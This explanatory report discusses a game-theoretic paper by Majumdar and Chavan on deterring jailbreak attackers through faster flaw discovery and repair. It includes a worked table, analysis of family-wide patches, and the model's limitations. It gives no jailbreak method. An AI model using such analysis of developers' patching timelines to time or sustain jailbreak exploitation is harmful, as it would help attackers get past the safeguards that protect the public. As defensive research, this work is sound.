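Suppose access to a jailbroken model is worth $10,000 a day to a criminal. Hiring one expert for the job costs $20,000, and the expert would take an average of 10 days to find a jailbreak. The condition then says that the developer's average time to find the flaw, multiplied by its average time to repair it, must be no more than 20 when both are in days. The formulas in the paper give these results:

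| Developer's time to find | Time to repair | Chance of a successful attack | Expected days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 55% | 5.5 |
| 5 days | 10 days | 37% | 3.7 |
| 10 days | 5 days | 37% | 1.8 |
| 10 days | 2 days | 0% | 0 |

Halving either time reduces the chance of an attack by the same amount, because the attacker's decision depends on the product of the two. Faster repair also shortens the attacks that still succeed, so it reduces the attacker's expected access further.

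Deterrence may cost the developer more than it saves. The most a developer would pay per unit of improvement to reach deterrence is proportional to its own loss from each day of attack. If the developer suffers a tenth of the harm and the public suffers the rest, the developer would pay only a tenth of what the total harm would justify. This is an inference from the formula, because Majumdar and Chavan do not divide the harm between the developer and others.

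### Repairs that cover a family

The game concerns a single flaw. When there are many flaws, a repair that covers a family of similar attacks saves the developer time, as in the earlier example of repeated patching. Majumdar and Chavan show that this holds even if some repairs fail.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each test tries one at random. If each repair blocks only the attack that the test found, the developer needs about 7,500 tests on average to find them all, because most tests near the end repeat attacks that have already been fixed. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, the average falls to about 520. If a repair blocks the whole family only half the time and otherwise blocks nothing, the average is about 1,040, still far fewer than when each repair blocks a single attack. But a family that testers rarely encounter can remain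 unfixed for a long time, however large it is.

Broad repairs should also help with deterrence, although the paper's game doesn't include them. With narrow repairs, an attacker needs only one of the ten variants in a family, while the developer has to find all ten. If one repair covers the whole family, the developer also needs to find only one.

### What the game leaves out

Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data". Their simulations confirm the formulas but don't test whether real attackers behave this way. The UK AI Security Institute's expert times give some idea of r for a few systems. To estimate m and μ, researchers would need developers to publish how long they take to find and repair jailbreaks, but OpenAI's 2026 documents give no typical repair time.

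The game also assumes that the attacker knows how quickly the developer works before acting. When developers keep their repair times secret, real attackers have to guess. If they wrongly believe that repairs take weeks, a fast developer will limit the damage but won't deter them. This is a reason to publish repair times, at least for fast developers.

The game also assumes the attacker wants a profit and gives up when the expected return is too low. People who look for jailbreaks out of curiosity may not count the time they spend as a loss. In practice, an attacker who loses the race can also look for another flaw, which isn't possible in the game.

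The benefit v may be the least realistic part for the most serious harms. A criminal who uses a model to run a hacking campaign gains more with each day of access, so a quick repair limits that gain. But someone who needs a single dangerous answer already has it when the developer begins the repair.
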